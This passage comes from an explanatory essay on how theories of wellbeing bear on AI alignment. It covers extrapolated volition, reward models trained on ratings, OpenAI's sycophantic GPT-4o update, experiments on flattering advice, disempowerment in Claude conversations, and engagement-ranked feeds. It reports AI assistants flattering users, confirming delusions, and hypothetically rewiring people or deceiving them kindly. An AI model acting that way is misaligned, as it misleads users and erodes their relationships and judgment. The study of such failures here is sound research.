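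The clause about the people we wish we were gives weight to desires about one's own desires. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but says he is protecting others. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. If he hated less, his plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

This approach corrects mistakes like Fred's about the boxes. It can also remove the incentive to rewire people, if the machine extrapolates from people as they were before it changed them. Rewiring Nadia the cellist wouldn't make it any easier to supply what the original Nadia would want on reflection. But if the machine started from the rewired Nadia, more facts might not help, because she could know everything about cellos and still want to lie on the ground.

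Carroll and colleagues classify the proposal as a privileged reward, because it picks out one set of preferences as correct. Even if the choice is right, the system might push people away from those preferences to satisfy them, as it did with Derek.

Yudkowsky's machine also has the same problems as the ideal advisor. It has to decide what to teach the imagined Clare about the convent and the stage, and in what order, and the result may depend on both. Yudkowsky uses the term "spread" for cases where an extrapolation could come out in several ways. If there is too much spread, he wants the machine to leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down safely. This precaution is sensible, but with it the method may give no answer to the questions on which people most need help.

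Rosati worried that an advisor could change so much that her wishes lost their authority for the actual person. Yudkowsky calls a similar gap "distance". Choosing box B is a short distance from Fred, because he would agree to it as soon as someone opened the boxes. At a long distance, Fred would find his own volition incomprehensible. Yudkowsky would let distant selves forbid things more easily than command them. If our remote successors would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp, the machine shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop us from destroying the cheesecake we have.

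This reduces the risk of a machine imposing a strange ideal on everyone. But a prohibition can be an imposition too, and Yudkowsky doesn't always defer to Fred's judgment. He thinks a human friend should stop extrapolating once Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people are too quick to interfere in each other's lives. He wouldn't apply that rule to a genie, since granting a wish that Fred doesn't realize is deadly seems to him little better than murder.

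Muehlhauser and Helm hope that extrapolation would make people's values simpler and more consistent. They suggest that a worshipper of Jesus and a worshipper of Allah might want more similar things if both learned that neither deity exists. They also suggest starting with how the brain values things. One system seems to consider consequences while another repeats whatever worked before, and the first may contain a consistent set of preferences that behavior hides. Finding those preferences might help a machine predict what someone would choose on reflection, but it wouldn't show that the person's good depends on that system alone. On Heathwood's view, we would still need to know what attracts her.

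They leave open which method of extrapolation to use, whose values to start from, and how far those values would converge. *Positive Alignment* (2026) doesn't assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a single coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026) objects that the machine has no standard to follow until the whole extrapolation problem is solved, and that the result could permit things we would want to rule out. For example, if idealized people approved of some kindly deception, the machine would deceive us. *Position* proposes fixed requirements of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness that no extrapolated wish could override.

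### Preferences or interests

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compares several targets for an AI system, including revealed preferences, informed preferences and interests.

Revealed preferences are those that a person's behavior shows, so a machine can observe the evidence for them. But many different sets of preferences fit the same behavior, and everyday choices show little about what someone would want in an emergency. Gabriel also raises problems unrelated to evidence. People want things that harm them, whether through ignorance, addiction or a wish to be hurt. They have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. And people with few opportunities may learn to want very little, so a machine that follows their preferences could perpetuate the injustice that shaped them.

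Informed preferences correct for mistakes, but Gabriel thinks they do little about harmful desires that don't come from mistakes. Following Hume, he argues that a person can have all the facts, reason perfectly about how to get what he wants, and still want to harm himself or others. The allergic diner stops wanting the pie when he learns about his allergy, but someone who wants to be ill won't. Philosophers such as Kant and Parfit would call some of these aims irrational, but Gabriel notes that they disagree about which aims reason requires.

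A machine that served people's interests would aim at what is objectively good for them, such as health, security, education, autonomy and relationships. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about this list than about what reason requires. The machine wouldn't help someone harm himself. It would also have a straightforward reason not to rewire Nadia, since she would lose her music, her independence and her sister's company even if she were satisfied.

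The drawback is that somebody has to write the list and decide how much each item matters. Suppose the designer gives health a lot of weight, and Nadia's practice is slowly ruining her back. The machine might then keep her away from the cello, although she knows about the damage and would rather play. If the designer gives autonomy more weight, the machine will let her play, but it may also decline to interfere with the man who wants to be ill. Asking Nadia how to weigh the items would make the machine depend on her preferences again, and someone would still have to decide which of them to use.

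Gabriel is wary of letting some people impose their values on everyone else. He also thinks interests are an incomplete guide, because stealing may be in someone's interest and still be wrong. He concludes that a machine should follow moral principles, chosen by a procedure that people with different beliefs could accept as fair. That might be the best way to govern a machine that affects everyone, but it wouldn't settle how well Nadia's life is going. People could reasonably agree on a rule that lets her play the cello until her back gives out, and still disagree about whether playing was good for her.

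## Assistants and feeds trained on what people choose

Companies train AI systems on what people choose. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn partly from people's ratings of their answers, and social media feeds learn from what people reply to and linger over. Both kinds of training use choices as a guide to what serves the user, much as economists infer welfare from what people buy.

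### From choices to a score

Suppose Leo asks an assistant whether he was wrong to miss his sister Grace's birthday dinner because he felt tired. The assistant could answer (A) that he needed the rest and did nothing wrong, or (B) that Grace was probably hurt and he should call her.

To train an assistant on comparisons like this, a company first shows pairs of answers to many raters, who pick the one they prefer. It then trains a separate program, called a reward model or preference model, to score answers so that higher scores predict the raters' choices. Finally, the assistant answers many questions, the reward model scores the answers, and the company adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI combines several such signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe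 and whether users like them.

Raters aren't perfectly consistent, so the company needs an assumption about how their choices depend on the scores. The usual one, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives in a general form, is that people mostly choose the option with the higher score, but make more mistakes when the scores are close. For two answers,

P(rater picks A) = e^(*β* r(A)) / (e^(*β* r(A)) + e^(*β* r(B))).

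Here r is the score, e is about 2.718, and *β* measures how reliably raters pick the higher-scoring answer. If *β* is 0, they choose at random. With *β* set to 1, A's score is about 1.1 higher than B's if 75 raters in 100 pick A, and about 2.2 higher if 90 do.

These scores reflect which answer people preferred and how often, but not whether either answer did any good. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the formula's result, so two harmful answers can have the same gap between their scores as two helpful ones.

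The size of the gap is also a poor guide to how much is at stake. Suppose 95 raters in 100 prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, a gap of about 2.9. In another pair, one answer warns that two medicines are dangerous together, but the warning makes it longer, so only 60 raters in 100 prefer it, a gap of about 0.4. The assistant then gets about seven times as much reward for good spelling as for the warning, because more raters agreed about the spelling.

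The formula doesn't establish that people choose what they want. Reversing the signs of *β* and every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged, but the formula then describes raters who are trying to pick the worse answer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that favoring simpler explanations of behavior doesn't rule out such possibilities. We dismiss the idea that raters are like this because of what we already know about people, which we couldn't learn from their choices alone.

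It also matters whose preference the score reflects. A paid rater who picks answer A for Leo is expressing her own preference about what a stranger should hear. She may pick it because it is kind, because it is shorter, or because she misses family dinners too. If Leo rates the answers himself, he does so before he knows whether Grace will forgive him, so his rating can't reflect how the advice turns out.

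Companies usually pool the choices of many raters. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, this is equivalent to the Borda count, the points system Helen tried for her three jobs. Which of two answers ranks higher can therefore depend on what other answers the raters saw.

### An update that users liked

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them too readily. Its responses also fueled people's anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

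The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that it can favor agreeable answers. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented scores show how this could happen. Suppose the main signal gives the critical answer to Leo 2 points and the flattering one 1 point, while the thumbs signal gives the critical answer 1 point and the flattering one 3. If the thumbs signal has weight *w*, the totals are:

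critical = 2 + *w*

flattering = 1 + 3*w*

The critical answer scores higher as long as *w* is below 1/2. Above 1/2, training pushes the assistant toward flattery, even though the main signal still favors the critical answer.

OpenAI's checks before the release didn't prevent this. A small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called that decision "the wrong call".

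This is a company's early account of its own mistake, and it gives no figures. The update combined several changes, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI also doesn't say what happened to anyone who took the model's advice.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from earlier that week, blames the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better target, but it still isn't the same as welfare. A man whose assistant has convinced him that his family is plotting against him might be satisfied with the assistant for years, as the deceived husband was with his marriage.

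### Advice after a quarrel

Experiments can isolate the effect of flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how common flattery is. They gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models, on average, told 51 percent of them that they were not at fault.

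Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people read about a dispute of this kind and took the point of view of the person at fault. They also read a randomly assigned AI response that either endorsed what that person had done or agreed with the forum. In the other experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a model set up to be either sycophantic or not.

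The table shows how the sycophantic groups' average answers differed from those of the other groups. All ratings were on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 2.04 higher | 1.04 higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 1.45 lower | 0.49 lower |
| Rated quality of the response | 9 percent higher | 9 percent higher |

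People in the sycophantic groups also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The results barely changed when the researchers controlled for personality, demographics and attitudes toward AI. One possible explanation is that the sycophantic responses mentioned the other person in the conflict less often.

Because the researchers assigned people at random, the difference between the models very likely caused these effects. But both experiments compared a flattering model with a more critical one, so part of the difference may come from the critical model making people feel guiltier than they would have on their own. It is also hard to know who was right in the real conflicts, and some people who became less willing to apologize may have had nothing to apologize for. Finally, the researchers measured only what people intended to do after a single conversation about a fairly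 minor conflict, not what they did.

To draw conclusions about welfare, we would need to know what else these people want. If Leo loves his sister Grace, flattery is like the allergic diner's cherry pie, because it satisfies a wish he has now and frustrates others later. His rating of the answer reflects only the present wish. But suppose Leo has wanted for years to see less of Grace, who treats him badly, and the flattering answer helps him stop feeling guilty about it. A preference theory could then count the answer as good for him. The experiment would record the same drop in his willingness to repair the relationship in both cases.

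### Highly rated conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use of an assistant by using an AI model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They call a person disempowered to the extent that his beliefs about reality are inaccurate, his value judgments aren't authentically his own, or his actions don't fit his values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For example, the potential was severe if the assistant confirmed a delusion, or if the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life. In one pattern, people repeatedly asked how to message a romantic interest, and the assistant told them the exact wording, which emojis to use and when to send it.

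Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. For an assistant with a hundred million conversations a day, that would still be about 76,000 daily. The rate of moderate or severe cases of any of the three kinds of disempowerment was about 8 percent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and below 1 percent in those about software development. These figures are approximate. The researchers report that over 95 percent of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so a conversation rated "moderate" could be one that a person would have called mild.

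Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This was true of all three kinds and consistent across subjects, so more generous ratings from people who talk about relationships than from programmers can't alone explain it.

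The researchers also looked for signs that users had actually been affected. Ratings were above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted in ways that didn't fit their values, for example by sending a message the assistant had drafted and then feeling that it wasn't really theirs. The low ratings don't necessarily mean that people rate accurately once they see the damage, because the classifier often recognized these cases by the user's expressions of regret, and people who express regret will presumably give low ratings. Similarly, some of the users with false beliefs had thanked the assistant, which was one of the signs that they believed it.

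The finding about potential is less vulnerable to this problem, but it has other limits. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody rated how the same conversation would have gone with a less accommodating assistant. Users also choose whether to give a rating.

A reward model doesn't necessarily favor disempowering answers, even when users rate them highly. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit such answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers picked the best from a smaller or larger number of them. If the reward model scored disempowering answers higher, picking from more answers should have made them more common, but the rate stayed roughly the same. So this reward model was better than raw thumbs ratings would suggest, although it didn't discourage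 disempowering answers either.

Disempowerment in this sense is also different from low welfare. Sharma and colleagues describe someone who values deep friendships, understands the people around him and keeps investing in his relationships, but has few close friends because people live far away. He isn't disempowered, yet he lacks something he very much wants. On a preference theory, someone may also be disempowered without having low welfare. The researchers acknowledge that the high ratings may reflect a robust human desire to defer. If a woman is glad all her life to let an assistant write her difficult letters, and would still be glad if she knew everything about how it works, a preference theory gives little basis for saying that this is bad for her. A single transcript can't show whether a user is like this woman or will come to regret deferring.

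Two randomized trials from 2025, which Sharma and colleagues cite, come closer to measuring welfare. Both studied the psychological effects of sustained AI use, and neither found clear long-term benefits to well-being. This suggests that people can keep using something, and like it, without being noticeably better off. It isn't evidence of harm, and even a long trial covers only a small part of a person's life.

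### A feed that holds people's attention

Social media companies mostly predict what each user will engage with and put that at the top of the feed, rather than asking people to compare posts. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking system used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. A reply counts as engagement even if the user wrote it in anger, and so does lingering on a tweet in disbelief.

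*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared this ranking with what users say they want. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking system would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

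Overall, readers rated the ranked tweets only slightly higher than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely ratings vary.) They rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. These political tweets also sounded much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. The ranked tweets made readers feel worse about people on the other side of politics. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed leads people to spend more time on the platform.

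Someone who keeps reading angry posts without liking them resembles the man in Quinn's example, who turns on every radio he can but sees nothing good in doing so. A system that learns only from this reader's behavior will keep showing more angry posts.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences, by taking each person's ten highest-rated tweets out of about twenty. This feed was happier, less angry and less partisan. It was less partisan mainly because it left out tweets from the other side of politics. It also contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People who got the feed they asked for might hear less from people who disagree with them. A preference theory can't easily call this a loss if they would rather not hear disagreement even when well informed.

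The study can't show whether either feed makes anyone's life better. It captured a single moment, and participants answered questions about tweets one at a time, which isn't how people normally use Twitter. They were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Their answers may describe the readers they would like to be, as Benjamin and colleagues suspected of respondents who said they cared little about status.

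Over a longer period, a feed also affects which accounts people follow and, if Russell is right, what they want. In that case, even a perfect match between a feed and its users' stated preferences would be weak evidence that the feed was serving them well.

### What a good assistant would do

One possible response to these findings is to look for better ways to measure what users want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that an assistant should instead follow norms suited to its role.

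Part of the argument is that training on ratings already works this way to some extent. Companies often ask raters whether an answer follows the instructions, or whether it is truthful and harmless, so raters judge whether it is good *as an answer*, much as one might judge whether a knife is a good knife. Such a judgment isn't a preference about the user's life, and it doesn't imply that getting the answer is good for the user overall.

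The paper accepts that a single score can work for narrow tasks. Someone planning a trip can usually say how much comfort she would give up to save money. But an assistant that helps her for years can't simply match her preferences, because they will change, conflict and leave some options unranked.

The paper suggests asking how a good assistant would behave:

- It wouldn't assume that it knows what someone wants, or that what she wants in one situation carries over to another.
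- When two options are hard to compare, as the convent and the stage were for Clare, it would help her make an informed choice without claiming to know which is best.
- It would sometimes put the values behind a request ahead of the request itself, while leaving room for those values to change.
- It might refuse to help someone harm other people.

These norms would let a company build a useful assistant without a welfare index for every user. A doctor can know that she should explain the risks of an operation without a theory of what makes her patient's life go well. But the norms don't always settle what to do. Leo asked whether he was wrong, and he may also value his relationship with Grace. To decide how hard to press him about her, the assistant needs some view of how much that relationship matters to him compared with an evening free of guilt.

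According to the paper, the norms should come from agreement among everyone the system affects. Where people haven't agreed, developers could use the norms people would agree to.

A preferentist, who holds that preferences are the basic standard, can ask why anyone should accept these norms, such as the norm that an assistant should explain someone's options to her rather than simply pick one. If the answer is that she would want it to explain them once she understood the alternatives, then the norm rests on her informed preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* allows this reply. It says that one possible justification for letting authors veto the use of an AI system to copy their work is that everyone would prefer this policy on reflection. Hare likewise used people's preferences to choose the simple principles that they should usually follow.

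The paper also offers a justification from Scanlon, that people who respect one another should follow principles nobody could reasonably reject. An author might reject a rule because it is unfair to him, and its unfairness is more than a fact about what he wants. A preferentist will ask what makes the rule unfair, and the dispute then becomes a general argument about ethics that has little to do with assistants.

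Even if the preferentist is right about where the norms come from, this doesn't support training on ratings alone. A thumbs-up expresses a local preference about one response, whereas a wish about how an assistant should treat you for years is closer to what Parfit called a global preference. Leo might press thumbs-up every time an assistant tells him he was right, but still vote for a rule against flattery because he knows how easily he falls for it. His vote wouldn't measure his welfare either, because he might want the assistant to respect his decisions even when they are bad for him.

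### Written rules and paternalism

Some developers publish the norms they want their assistants to follow, and can use these documents to produce more training data. Anthropic, for example, published a constitution for Claude in January 2026, and OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2025.

Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to consider what a user wants now, the goals behind the request, and the user's long-term well-being. It tells Claude not to flatter people or encourage them to depend on it when this isn't in their interest. Relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, in which case Claude can just write it. If they have said they want to improve, Claude should help them learn.

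This is an informed-preference test, and it shares some difficulties with Railton's ideal advisor. Claude has to guess from a short conversation what someone would endorse on reflection, and the person may never have thought about it. The test is easier to apply than Railton's, though, because it usually concerns one habit rather than a whole life.

OpenAI's Model Spec puts more emphasis on helping users pursue their own aims, and tells the assistant not to steer them toward an agenda of its own. It discouraged sycophancy even before the GPT-4o update, so a written rule was not enough to prevent the problem. The October 2025 revision added guidance against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. This partly protects a person's long-term interests, even if he would rather talk to the assistant than to anyone else.

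Any rule that has an assistant consider more than what a user asks for risks paternalism, meaning interference with people's choices for their own good. Both documents include limits on this. Anthropic's says that if a legal activity is dangerous only to the user, Claude should generally lean toward respecting the user's autonomy. OpenAI's discourages lecturing people. Neither gives a formula for weighing autonomy against well-being, which is understandable, since a formula would need the kind of index philosophers have struggled to construct.

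Trying to protect someone's autonomy can also be paternalistic. Sharma and colleagues argue that people have to discover their values for themselves, and that an AI system that substitutes its own judgments risks disempowering them, even if it means well. When they tested the reward model, they counted it as disempowering to directly answer someone who had handed over a value judgment, but not to refuse, ask for the person's consent first or point him back to his own values. This makes sense for a user who asks an assistant to settle every moral question in his life. But Leo asked only whether he was wrong to miss a dinner, and he might feel patronized if the assistant asked what he values in a sibling. A friend who thought Grace was hurt would probably tell him so and let him decide whether to call her.
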